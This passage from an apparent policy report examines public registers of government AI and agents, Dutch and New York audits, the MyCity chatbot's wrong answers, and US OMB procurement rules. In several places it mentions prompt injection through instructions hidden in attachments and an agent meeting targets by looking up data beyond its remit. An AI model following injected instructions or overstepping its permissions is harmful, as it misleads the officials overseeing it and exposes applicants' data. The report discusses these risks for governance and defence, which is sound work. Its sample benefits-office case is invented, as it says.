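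Neither the Dutch standard nor New York's form has a version for agents. Officials edited Amsterdam's *Gripvol Advice Tool* entry in the Algorithm Register in July 2026, but it still follows the standard that the Dutch government adopted in December 2023. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wants new control measures for agentic AI and has asked the government to invest in the register. Adding fields for agents would be an inexpensive first step.

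### A sample entry

This is what the benefits office might publish. The companies, dates and test results are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Benefits application agent |
| Responsible office | City benefits office. The head of applications is accountable for what the agent does. |
| Contact | Phone the office or visit the counter. An employee can explain your case and redo any step by hand. |
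| Purpose | Checks applications for income support, asks for missing documents and drafts decisions. The office does not use it to look for fraud. |
| Legal basis | The city's duty to decide applications for income support |
| Status | In use since March 2026 |
| Scale | About 400 applications each working day, with about 25 actions on each |
| Contractor | Example Casework Ltd |
| Model | Example Models Inc., version 4.1 |
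| How it works | Reads the application, compares it with official records and chooses the next step from what it finds. Passes the case to an employee if it cannot resolve a conflict between records. |
| What it can read | Applications and attachments, addresses, households and earnings |
| What it can change or send | Case notes and letters to applicants. It cannot make payments or change the population register or income data. |
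| Actions that need approval | Sending any letter that grants, refuses or changes a benefit |
| Actions without approval | Looking up records, writing case notes, sending requests for missing documents |
| Human oversight | Eight caseworkers each review about 50 decision letters a day. They see the application and the records behind each draft, and can reject or rewrite it. |
| Where the data go | To the model provider, which deletes them after 30 days and does not train on them |
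| Memory | Keeps notes on a case until it closes. Carries nothing over to another applicant's case. |
| Other agents | Cannot start or instruct other agents |
| How to stop it | The duty manager can stop one case or the whole agent. Employees then take over the open applications. |
| Records | The office logs every action and gives applicants the log of their own case on request. |
| Main risks | Misreading a document, writing to the wrong person, following instructions hidden in an attachment |
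| Tests | In May 2026, caseworkers compared 500 drafts with their own decisions and found 12 errors. They have not yet repeated this with version 4.1. |
| Impact assessment | Data protection assessment, with a summary on the city's website |
| Last change to the agent | 14 September 2026: new model version |
| Last change to this entry | 15 September 2026 |
| Withheld | The agent's full instructions and security settings. The city auditor has seen both. |

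Most residents will not read 26 rows, so the office could follow Helsinki and put a short overview first, listing the agent's purpose, the actions that need approval and the contact.

The daily number of letters per caseworker is worth publishing, though no current form requires it. At 50 letters a day, a caseworker who did nothing else for eight hours would have just under ten minutes for each. If the office cut the team from eight caseworkers to two, each letter would get less than two and a half minutes. "An employee approves every decision" would be true in both cases, but the smaller team would have little chance of catching a misread payslip.

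The entry also shows choices that people might dispute. The agent can request a missing document without approval, and its letter could reach the wrong person or disclose something about the applicant's income. The office may have good reasons for allowing this, since approving every request would slow down applications, but a council member can object only if she knows about it. Anyone who reads the test results can also see that they predate the current model.

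### What to keep out of the public version

A register entry should leave out details that would help an attacker, such as the benefits agent's exact instructions, security filters, account names and network addresses. Someone who knew the instructions and filters, for example, could more easily write an attachment that got past them. Residents lose little from these omissions if they can still learn that the agent reads attachments and sends letters.

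Secrecy also has drawbacks. An experienced attacker can guess much of what an office withholds, while outside experts who might have spotted a weakness can't see the information they need to find it. The office should therefore withhold only specific details and publish the rest of the field.

Trade secrets need a similar distinction. A contractor may have put work into the agent's instructions and have a fair reason to keep them from competitors. It has no such claim over the agent's permissions, because those are the city's decisions about its own records. New York's entries show how much information confidentiality can keep from the public. The city's investigation department lists its facial recognition vendor as "Not disclosable" because of confidentiality agreements, though it explains that a trained examiner evaluates each possible match. Another unit uses commercial data from a firm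 called TargetSmart to find people who may be eligible for benefits. Its entry describes the training and input data as part of the vendor's proprietary processes, so residents cannot find out where the firm got its information about them.

A register can handle this with two tiers. The public tier would contain an entry like the sample above. An internal tier, open to auditors and regulators, would add the full instructions, exact configuration, security tests and names of the staff on duty. The Dutch standard already has most of what this needs. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties expects internal registers to hold extra information, such as who is responsible for an algorithm. The form also has a hidden field for the entry's reference number in the organisation's own records, which an auditor could use to find the internal entry.

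Officials may move anything awkward into the internal tier. To prevent that, the people who run the register could fix a list of fields that must always be public, including permissions, approvals, the means of stopping the agent and the date of its last change. If the office withholds anything else, it should state what, why, and who outside the office has seen it. Amsterdam's link to an internal SharePoint file, which members of the public can't open, provides none of this information.

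### Templates written by suppliers

An entry this long takes time to write, and many municipalities buy the same software, so the Dutch register lets suppliers write part of the text. Its web form gained nine supplier templates in February 2024, according to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024), and more followed, including one from Amsterdam for its system that sorts complaints about public space. Centric, a Dutch software company, prepared text for software that handles address registrations, covering its purpose and impact and even giving its status as "in use".

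A template written by the supplier can save a lot of work. If 50 municipalities each spent four hours describing the same product, the total would be 200 hours. If the supplier spent four hours on a template and each municipality spent an hour checking it, the total would be 54. The supplier also knows the product better than most of its customers do. According to Digital Government, the interior ministry wants 1,600 published descriptions in 2026, and templates make that target much easier to reach.

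But officials may copy the text without adding anything. Leeuwarden's entry for a benefits application system, the Algorithm Register's *Social domain*, begins with the number of municipalities that use the algorithm, about 50. The Hague's entry for a similar system, *Application for benefits Assistance /Bbz Maintenance*, begins with its use by the largest Dutch municipalities. A city is unlikely to begin a description of its own system that way, so both texts probably came from a supplier. Both entries leave blank the start date and the impact assessment, which a supplier could not fill in for its customers.

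Copying a contractor's template would do more damage with agents, because two offices can give the same product different permissions. The template would probably list every tool the product supports, so the housing office, whose agent cannot send letters, would publish a false entry by copying it unchanged. A copied entry could also omit a tool that an office had connected but the template did not mention.

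The contractor and the office should therefore each write part of the form. The contractor can describe the model, the memory, how the agent generally works and its known risks. The office should fill in the permissions, approvals, oversight, stopping procedure and contact itself, using its own settings and without pre-filled text. The form should show who wrote each part. If the office has to ask the contractor what the agent is allowed to change, it should get the answer before the agent handles another application.

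## Checking whether a register is complete and of use

Officials compile a register from what they know and choose to report. If one of them forgets a tool, leaves it out on purpose or misreads the definition, readers have no way to notice. Auditors therefore have to search other records for tools missing from the register. They also have to check whether the published entries are true, usually by testing the tools.

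### How an auditor finds omissions

Purchase records are the easiest place to start. An auditor can search a city's contracts and invoices for companies that sell AI, then ask about every product missing from the register. Network logs, which list the outside services the city's computers contact, can reveal free tools. She can also survey employees. Journalists and campaigners have less access, but they can file freedom-of-information requests for documents such as impact assessments. Each method would find different things at the benefits office.

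| Where the auditor looks | What she could find | What she would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | The contractor's agent | A free assistant that a caseworker signed up for |
| Network logs | Software on office computers that contacts a model provider | An AI feature that runs on a supplier's own computers |
| Information requests | Risk assessments and test results | Tools that nobody documented |
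| Staff survey | Assistants that caseworkers built themselves | Tools that staff don't recognise as AI or don't want to admit to |

An auditor can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many tools are missing from both, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose she finds 40 AI tools in a city's purchase records and 30 through a staff survey, with 20 on both lists. The survey found half of the purchased tools. If it also found half of all the others, the city has 60 tools (40 × 30 ÷ 20). She has seen 50 different tools, so about 10 are still missing. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't change a tool's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful here, because employees may be less willing to mention a tool that nobody approved or bought. If so, the true total is above 60.

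Most published checks are simpler than this. Auditors asked agencies which algorithms they used, or compared the register with documents and news reports.

### Dutch checks

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations to list every AI system they used or had used. All 70 replied, according to the full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. They listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use and 167 were still experiments. Only 5 percent of the 433 were in the Algorithm Register, according to the Court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). Even if all of these roughly 22 systems were in use, the register covered less than a fifth of the 120 in use.

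Some of the unregistered systems were properly left out. When members of parliament asked about the 5 percent, the government answered that not every AI system has to be in the register (Tweede Kamer, 2025). But the count of 433 was too low, because it left out military and intelligence systems and any "ad hoc" use by employees of programs such as ChatGPT (NL Times, 2024). The Netherlands Court of Audit also warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. That classification gives them an easy reason not to register the systems.

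The 5 percent figure is now out of date. The register gained its 100th organisation in March 2024 and its 1,000th algorithm in July 2025, according to Digital Government, and it has grown by several hundred entries since. These counts can't be used to update the percentage, because the register also accepts simple rule-based software that the Court of Audit did not count.

In December 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom published *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study that compared the register entries of the ten largest Dutch municipalities with news reports and the municipalities' own statements. Bagchi also filed an information request with each municipality for every impact assessment of algorithms used in welfare or law enforcement since January 2022 to profile people for risk or look for fraud. She could not ask for a list of algorithms, because Dutch law only obliges public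 bodies to release documents that already exist.

| Municipality | Register entries | Response to the information request |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | Sent documents three to four months late |
| Utrecht | 41 | Sent documents three to four months late |
| The Hague | 37 | Had sent nothing after more than six months |
| Rotterdam | 18 | Never replied, but published some documents after seven months |
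| Groningen | 15 | Sent documents a little late |
| Tilburg | 13 | Had no impact assessments |
| Eindhoven | 2 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Almere | 1 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Breda | 0 | Had sent nothing after more than six months |
| Nijmegen | 0 | Sent documents on time |

Several of the low counts are clearly wrong. Rotterdam's audit office identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms, more than three times the city's 18 entries. Breda had no entries, but journalists at Follow the Money found in 2024 that it had searched data on poor neighbourhoods for signs of fraud and organised crime. Officials then made intrusive home visits, and the municipality knew it had no legal basis for the data searches. Eindhoven first told Bagchi that her request was too large and that only one employee knew the algorithms in question. A month later it said it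 had no algorithms of that kind.

Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025) calls for compulsory registration of high-impact algorithms, so the group had a position to argue. Still, its strongest examples come from a municipal audit office and other journalists. The study is less useful as a guide to small municipalities, which have fewer algorithms and fewer people to describe them.

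An auditor can find some faults from the register alone. For example, the municipality of Berkelland uses an algorithm that alerts it when residents fall behind on their bills. In the Algorithm Register, the municipality classes the algorithm as "impactful" but leaves the impact assessment field blank. A simple program could list every entry with that combination.

### American checks

US federal agencies must compile AI inventories, and auditors found gaps in those too. In December 2023 GAO compared the inventories of 23 agencies with the government's reporting instructions. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of those had given complete information on every use. The other 15 had left out required details, such as whether a use was still in development, or had made mistakes. Two had listed software they later decided was not AI. GAO's comparison was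 a good test of what agencies had written down, but it could not reveal uses they had never reported.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits the city from outside, did find unreported tools. His auditors examined four city agencies for 2019 to 2022. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that the education department had not disclosed Teach to One 360, which uses AI to create personalised lesson plans. Agencies could also avoid reporting tools that were still on trial. The buildings department allowed approved facade inspectors to use AI, but it kept no record of their tools and did not think it was responsible for overseeing them.

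The city did not publish every tool that agencies reported. For 2020, agencies reported 23 tools and the city published 16. The omitted tools included some from the probation department that the city had decided it did not need to disclose. An auditor who compared only the agencies' software with their submissions would have missed these omissions, so she also needs to compare the submissions with the published list.

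The comptroller's office followed up in August 2026 and found that the city still had no complete inventory. The city had only partly carried out each of the comptroller's three 2023 recommendations, the office concluded, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city's technology office had yet to finish its rules for approving AI tools and for monitoring their accuracy and bias. The technology office responded by pointing to the record number of tools in its latest list, City & State reported. A longer list is welcome, but it may only mean that agencies are using more AI.

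New York State has its own AI inventory, separate from the city's. Only 13 of about 100 state agencies reported using any AI, and they listed 19 programs in total. A journalist found omissions using only public information, by comparing the inventory with contract records and the agencies' own publicity (Zou, 2026, *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*). The motor vehicles department had listed a translation tool but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010. The state police are not in the inventory, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service.

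State agencies can ask to keep a tool out of the public inventory for privacy or safety reasons, and the state has not published how many agencies have asked. So a reader who notices a missing tool can't tell whether the agency forgot it or got permission to withhold it. Publishing the number of withheld tools would at least show how much is missing, without revealing what any of them do.

### The dispute over what registers achieve

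In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020), the philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers as an example for others to learn from. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the registers were informative, but argued that a city that chooses what to publish will show its harmless systems and leave out the contested ones. They called such efforts "ethics theater" and were especially worried about welfare, where automated systems had already done harm.

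Later evidence mostly supports Cath and Jansen on what cities leave out. In the clearest case, Tilburg published 13 algorithms at once, none of which profiled people or looked for fraud, but Bagchi found that the city did use algorithms of the kind she had asked about. The New York State inventory similarly lists translation but leaves out facial recognition.

Amsterdam's register and New York City's list both contain exceptions. Amsterdam's includes the city's programme for young people at risk of committing crimes, which once used an algorithm to predict who would offend, but the entry does not make clear what kind of algorithm it was. New York's has a long entry on the city's disputed child-welfare model. Reporting is compulsory there, which probably helps, though Teach to One 360 was still left off the list.

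The Dutch results are mixed on whether keeping a register makes a city better at answering questions about its algorithms. If it did, Floridi's optimism would be easier to defend. Amsterdam and Utrecht have the most entries, and they also released by far the most impact assessments, including some that Bagchi had not asked for. But The Hague has 37 entries and had sent her nothing, while Nijmegen has none and was the only municipality to send its documents on time. With only ten municipalities, a few well-organised employees could explain the whole pattern.

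Officials' attitudes are another obstacle. In December 2024 a group of Dutch civil society organisations reported that public bodies saw transparency as a risk and waited for one another to take the lead. Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) adds that many of these bodies lacked knowledge of their own algorithms and control over them. The group considered the promise of a complete register in 2025 unattainable. The Dutch interior ministry seems to accept the problem. According to Digital Government, it has asked the government's audit service to examine how organisations experience the publication process and how consistently they fill in their entries.

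There is much less evidence on who reads registers. In the summer of 2025, New York held four public sessions in Queens libraries about its list. Each drew 10 to 30 people, for a total of at most 120 in a city of more than eight million. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation still changed its form because of their comments, adding questions on autonomy and frequency of use. Journalists also read the list. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) used it to report which city offices had ChatGPT and what for.

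A register can therefore be useful with very few readers, if some of them write about it or complain. The benefit is smaller than Floridi hoped for, but "theater" is too harsh a word for a list that has changed in response to its readers. Cases where a register entry led a city to stop using a tool are harder to find, and New York's best-known failure became public in another way.

### The MyCity chatbot

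New York launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. According to its entry in the city's list, the chatbot "answers questions about permits, licenses, regulations, and other business requirements", with references and links. The form has no field for errors (see the previous section).

*Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (The Markup, 2026) recounts how reporters from two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested the chatbot with questions. According to its answers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal, and businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Its answers also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and it could not give the correct minimum wage.

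The reporters published in the last week of March 2024. The city's list for 2023, the first that could include the chatbot, was due on 31 March. So even a perfect entry would have come too late to warn the businesses that had used the chatbot over the previous six months.

The city left the chatbot online (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged problems and said the city was fixing them. A new notice told visitors to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice" (The Markup, 2024, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*), which was odd for a service whose stated purpose was to explain the city's regulations. The city also improved some answers and apparently narrowed the questions the chatbot would answer.

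More than a year later, the chatbot was still unreliable. The city's comptroller, a separate official from the state comptroller, tested it for the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When the auditors asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It failed to help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered once the auditors put the words in a more usual order. The auditors pointed out that this would be hardest on people who speak English as a second language.

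The technology office replied that the chatbot was more than 95 percent accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people had asked. With all questions included, the figures for August 2025 fell to between 84.8 and 92.7 percent. The office had also left out answers it had marked as having "room for improvement".

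The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71 percent dissatisfaction. The office put negative feedback at about 2.25 percent, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200. Neither figure measures how often the answers were wrong. Annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating, so 71 percent probably overstates dissatisfaction, but the office's method treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

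The city shut down the chatbot after a change of mayor. A member of Zohran Mamdani's transition team had seen the reporting and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. In January 2026 Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. It was offline by 4 February. The city's list gives the month of the shutdown but not the reason.

The MyCity entry described the chatbot's purpose without obvious errors, but readers also needed to know how well the chatbot worked. If the city had published its accuracy figures in the entry and explained how it calculated them, outsiders could have challenged the method long before the audit.

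### New York's new oversight office

The City Council has tried to fill this gap with a package of bills called the GUARD Act. The council passed the package unanimously on 25 November 2025, in at least its third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms, according to City & State (2025). The main bill, Int 199, and a companion bill, Int 926, both became law. Int 199 creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, and Int 926 requires the office to set minimum standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI that affects the public.

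Int 199 requires the office to analyse the tools that agencies use and assess their risks before deployment. The office must also take complaints from the public, carry out "corrective action" and report its results to the council and the mayor, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The New York City Council (2025) announced that the standards under Int 926 should cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. A third bill, Int 1024, requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment. The office will also take over the yearly list under Local Law 35.

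These powers are much stronger than the city's previous ones. City & State reported that the technology office's own risk assessments have been voluntary or consultative. An office with the new powers could have tested MyCity before its launch and ordered corrections when the wrong answers came to light. But the office can assess a tool before deployment only if somebody tells it that the deployment is coming. The bill's official summary includes no duty to search for undeclared tools, so the office may depend on the same self-reporting that produced the gaps in the list.

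The law required the city to create the office by June 2026. In July, City & State found no sign of it, although the budget included $1.4 million for six employees. City Hall told City & State that month that the work was moving ahead, but as of August it had announced nothing further.

Six people could manage the current list, at about 14 tools each. If 1,000 caseworkers each built an agent, as in the earlier example, each of the six would have about 180.

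### What gets harder with agents

Omissions will probably become more common. The Dutch Court of Audit could leave out employees' ad hoc use of ChatGPT and still produce a meaningful count, because in 2024 employees mostly used it to produce text. An employee can now build an agent in an afternoon without generating an invoice that an auditor could find or an impact assessment that a journalist could request.

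Entries will also go out of date faster. If the benefits office changes its agent's tools or permissions every month, a yearly audit would examine only one of the 12 versions.

Outsiders will find agents harder to test than chatbots. Anyone could type a question into MyCity and compare the answer with the law, but nobody outside the benefits office can give its agent a practice case. An applicant sees only her own letters. Journalists could collect letters from many applicants, but they would not know which records the agent had looked up or ignored. As with the auditors' trash question, a chatbot can fail once and succeed a minute later, so testers need to run the same case many times on an agent that chooses its own steps.

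An accuracy figure can also be more misleading for an agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot that answers 95 percent of questions correctly may be tolerable for some purposes. But if the benefits agent got each of its 25 actions right 95 percent of the time, and the errors were independent and never corrected, it would complete only 28 percent of applications without a mistake. A register should therefore give the share of whole cases that an agent handles correctly.

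A technical inventory could fix some of this. It is a list of software accounts and what each can read, change or send, which the city's access system produces automatically. An agent needs some form of access to open a mailbox or write in a case file, so if the city gave every agent its own account, the caseworker's document-chaser would be on the list the day after she connected it to her email. A program could compare the list with the register every night and flag any agent without an entry, any entry with outdated permissions and any registered agent that no longer had an account.

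The city could keep the full inventory internal, because publishing it would help attackers, and let auditors draw samples from it. Sampling would make the work manageable for six people. If the auditors picked 60 agents at random and all had accurate entries, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one agent in 20 had a missing or wrong entry. That calculation requires a full list to sample from.

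The inventory would still miss agents that use an employee's own password, because their activity looks like the employee's. The city can forbid this but will not catch every case. The inventory would also miss agents on other people's computers, such as any that New York's facade inspectors use, and new features that a supplier adds to a product that already has an account. It also would not help with MyCity's main fault, which was that the chatbot gave wrong answers. The city knew about the chatbot and had listed it, but people still had to ask it questions to discover the errors.

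## Setting requirements before an agent is bought

Reporters and auditors found the MyCity chatbot's errors by asking it questions after the city had launched it. A buyer can ask these questions earlier, while vendors are still competing for the contract. OMB has written a series of memos on what US federal agencies should require from AI vendors, and when. The memos don't bind cities, but a city could copy them. To see how well they suit agents, suppose a federal agency is buying the benefits agent.

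### From the 2024 memos to the current ones

In March 2024, the Biden administration's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-24-10, a memo that required minimum safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. That September, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, extended the safeguards to purchases. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to bring existing contracts for such AI into line. The Trump administration replaced both memos in April 2025.

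Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found that the replacements kept most of the earlier structure, including the rule that an agency must meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo, so she has a stake in showing that it lasted. But Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared the two memos on AI use and also found many of the same practices in both. The main losses she lists are a duty to notify the public in plain language and people's right to opt out.

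Three memos are now in force:

- OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI.
- OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how they buy it. It applies to contracts that agencies have put out to bid since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them.
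- OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, adds conditions for large language models, including the one inside the benefits agent. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

OMB issued eleven more memos in the first half of 2026, none specifically about AI. Newer guidance has come from the federal personnel office and the Pentagon. None of the three memos covers national security systems. A White House directive of June 2026 pushes the agencies that run these systems to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

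### A purchase from start to finish

Under M-25-22, a purchase begins with a team of officials from across the agency listing the risks of the planned system. The agency must also identify the uses it can reasonably foresee and make an initial judgement on whether any is high-impact. This is difficult when the system is an agent, because an office can add a use later by connecting another tool. Suppose the agency bought the benefits agent just to file documents, then connected the letters tool six months later. The initial judgement, though reasonable when made, would then be wrong.

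Some purchases never reach a team because OMB exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. To decide whether a product qualifies, an agency considers whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. An ordinary email program meets both conditions, so an agent built into one could escape the purchase rules even if it answered the public by itself. OMB's examples of exempt features are spelling correction and suggested text, which are much less risky than such an agent. M-26-04 closes part of this gap by requiring agencies to request information about language models inside other products too.

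M-25-22 also exempts AI that a contractor chooses to use. If the agency hired a firm to process applications and the firm decided to use an agent, the memo would not cover that agent. The agency would only have to consider whether to require the firm to disclose it.

During market research, agencies should see products demonstrated in realistic conditions where practicable. OMB also strongly encourages them to specify the results they want instead of the method. The benefits agency might require correct drafts for 98 percent of applications within two days. This works well for most software, but an agent could reach the target in an unacceptable way, such as by looking up the incomes of an applicant's relatives. The agency should therefore also specify what the agent may not do.

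The agency next publishes a solicitation, or invitation to bid. When practicable, the solicitation must disclose that a use is high-impact or likely to become so. It must also tell vendors what documentation they will have to provide. Under M-26-04, the agency must request the acceptable use policy for any language model, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the memo's principles. The agency can also request more, such as the results of bias tests or any changes the vendor made to another company's model. Knowing about such changes is especially useful for the benefits agent, whose contractor did not make the model. OMB concedes that a reseller's answers will depend on how willing the model's developer is to help.

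The Pentagon has turned M-26-04 into text that its buyers can copy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that the Pentagon issued on 20 October 2026. The first is a memo in which the office that wants the product selects the transparency requirements. The others contain wording for the solicitation and the contract. Each part of the military must follow the White House directives but can adapt the wording to the risk of a purchase. The templates cover truthfulness and political neutrality, but the same format would suit permissions. An office would tick the tools its agent may have and copy the matching text into the solicitation.

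Before choosing a vendor, the agency must test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the product, for example every quarter. Independent evaluations must use the agency's own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see. The contract also cannot stop officials from sharing the vendor's test results inside the agency. OMB did not extend that protection to publication, so an agency that wants to publish test results in a register has to negotiate for the right.

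The agency must authorise the system's security before deployment and monitor its performance afterwards. Where practicable, it should set criteria for when to stop using the system. When a contract ends, the agency should agree with the vendor on how it will keep access to its data. For the benefits agent, that data should include the action record, since an applicant may appeal against a decision after the vendor has left.

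OMB uses weaker wording for updates. It encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before release, and asks them to consider requiring notice of new features. An agent can gain a new tool in an update, so a buyer should require both.

### The minimum practices for high-impact AI

OMB requires seven practices for any high-impact use.

| Minimum practice in M-25-21 | What the agency could do for the benefits agent |
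|---|---|
| Test before deployment. An agency without access to the model can query the service and observe the outputs. | Run practice applications and check the lookups and case notes as well as the letters |
| Complete an impact assessment covering purpose, data, costs and effects on rights. A colleague who did not develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk. | Assess wrong refusals, misdirected letters and unnecessary lookups separately |
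| Monitor for harm and for changes in the system or its context | Track errors by type of applicant, and after each change of tools |
| Train the people who operate it | Teach caseworkers to check the records behind a draft |
| Provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | Block decision letters until a caseworker approves them |
| Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Have an employee redo the case from the original documents |
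| Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate | Put a contact for reporting errors in every letter |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Of four agencies whose compliance plans Langevin examined, two expected to grant no waivers and the other two had not disclosed any.

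The second way is a pilot. A trial of "limited scale and duration" is exempt if the chief AI officer approves it, although the agency must still follow the practices where practicable and should let people opt out when possible. OMB sets no numerical limit on scale or duration. If the agency ran the benefits agent on every application for three months and called it a pilot, the agent would handle about 25,000 applications, each affecting someone's income, and make 625,000 tool calls. An agency could instead limit the pilot to a few hundred applications and have employees decide each one separately for comparison.

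### Is the benefits agent high-impact?

The seven practices apply only if the agent's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects on rights or safety. M-25-21 lists uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including decisions on requests for critical federal benefits, but the list covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An official can therefore escape the presumption by explaining in writing to the chief AI officer why the agent's output isn't a principal basis.

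The two memos word the test differently. M-25-21 refers to "a principal basis" for a decision, while a footnote in M-25-22 refers to "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. If an agent's summary and a caseworker's judgement both shaped a refusal, the summary could therefore meet M-25-21's test and fail the footnote's. Agencies should use M-25-21's wording, since the footnote is presented as using that memo's definition.

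OMB states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so the benefits agent could qualify even though caseworkers approve all its decision letters.

The test is easiest to apply to a single output, such as a risk score that an official can use or ignore, but an agent's influence is spread over many steps. Suppose two people in the income data share the applicant's name, and the benefits agent picks the wrong one. It copies that person's earnings into the case file, notes that they exceed the limit and drafts a refusal. The caseworker sees a tidy summary and approves the letter. The agent's steps together led to the refusal, but an official could describe them as search, data entry, summarising and drafting, none of which sounds like a decision on a benefit.

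M-25-21 leaves room for that argument. In a footnote, OMB accepts that AI can be part of a "decision or activity pipeline" in a high-impact area without being high-impact itself. This is reasonable for a program that straightens scanned pages, but an agent can carry out most of the pipeline. Elsewhere, OMB recognises that AI can create risks when it only informs a decision or "silently declines to take an action". An agent that never looked for a second person with the same name would be an example. But that passage describes risks and does not define which uses are high-impact.

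An agency should therefore apply the test to everything the agent does between receiving an application and drafting the letter. By that test, the benefits agent is clearly high-impact, because it chooses which records to consult and which facts to pass on, and the caseworker mostly sees what it selected. The version that only files documents is harder to classify, because a document in the wrong file can also lead to a refusal.

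### The personnel office's reading of the test

A federal agency has already published a detailed argument for treating many uses as not high-impact. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) is a memo of 27 August from the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy. OMB presumes that hiring and pre-employment screening are high-impact. OPM nevertheless considers four kinds of use to be generally outside the category:

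- drafting job announcements and interview questions
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, including résumé screening
- checking a file for missing documents before a job offer
- analysing completed hiring rounds

Drafting and analysis are fairly easy to accept because neither picks out an applicant, but résumé screening is controversial. According to OPM, a summary of an applicant's qualifications is typically not a principal basis for the decision if the official reviews the whole application and would reach the same result from the source documents. OPM applies similar reasoning to AI that scores and ranks candidates, if an official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers. The official may review how the AI reached a score "in summary form", which is a much weaker check than reading the application.

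The memo does set limits. OPM tells agencies to look at what actually justifies a decision, whatever the formal procedure. If officials simply approve the AI's output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. Agencies must still document each determination. OPM consulted OMB but describes the conclusions as its own views, and M-25-21 prevails if it conflicts with the memo.

OPM wrote the memo because it thought agencies were being too careful. Its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* complains that hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies were "overly cautious" in interpreting the high-impact standard. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the guidance generally positive because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool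 can greatly affect who gets a job and still avoid the minimum practices, and he found the treatment of applicant evaluation the most striking example.

Anex-Ries has the better argument. OPM's conditions would protect applicants if officials met them, but much of the time AI saves comes from officials reading less. The busier the office, the less likely they are to review every application in full. Labelling a use high-impact would require the agency to test and monitor the tool but, as OPM points out, would not ban it. Testing and monitoring seem a modest burden when a mistake can keep someone from getting a job.

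OPM's standard would be demanding to meet with the benefits agent. A caseworker has about ten minutes for each letter, so checking all 25 of the agent's actions would allow about 23 seconds per action and leave no time for the letter itself. Most actions don't need a full check, but the caseworker can't tell which ones do without looking at each one.

An agency could test whether its reviewers are independent. It might mix 100 drafts with a wrong income figure into the normal work, block them from being sent, and count how many the caseworkers approve. If they approved 60, the agent would be deciding many cases regardless of the official procedure. In OPM's model form for these determinations, the agency already promises to reconsider if tests show that its review controls aren't working.

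### Tools, permissions and autonomy in the memos

The memos cover agents. The legal definition of AI that OMB uses mentions "an intelligent software agent", as Friedler and Selbst point out, and M-25-21 covers systems with any degree of autonomy. The memo excludes software whose behaviour depends only on rules that people wrote, which would rule out many older office scripts but not the benefits agent.

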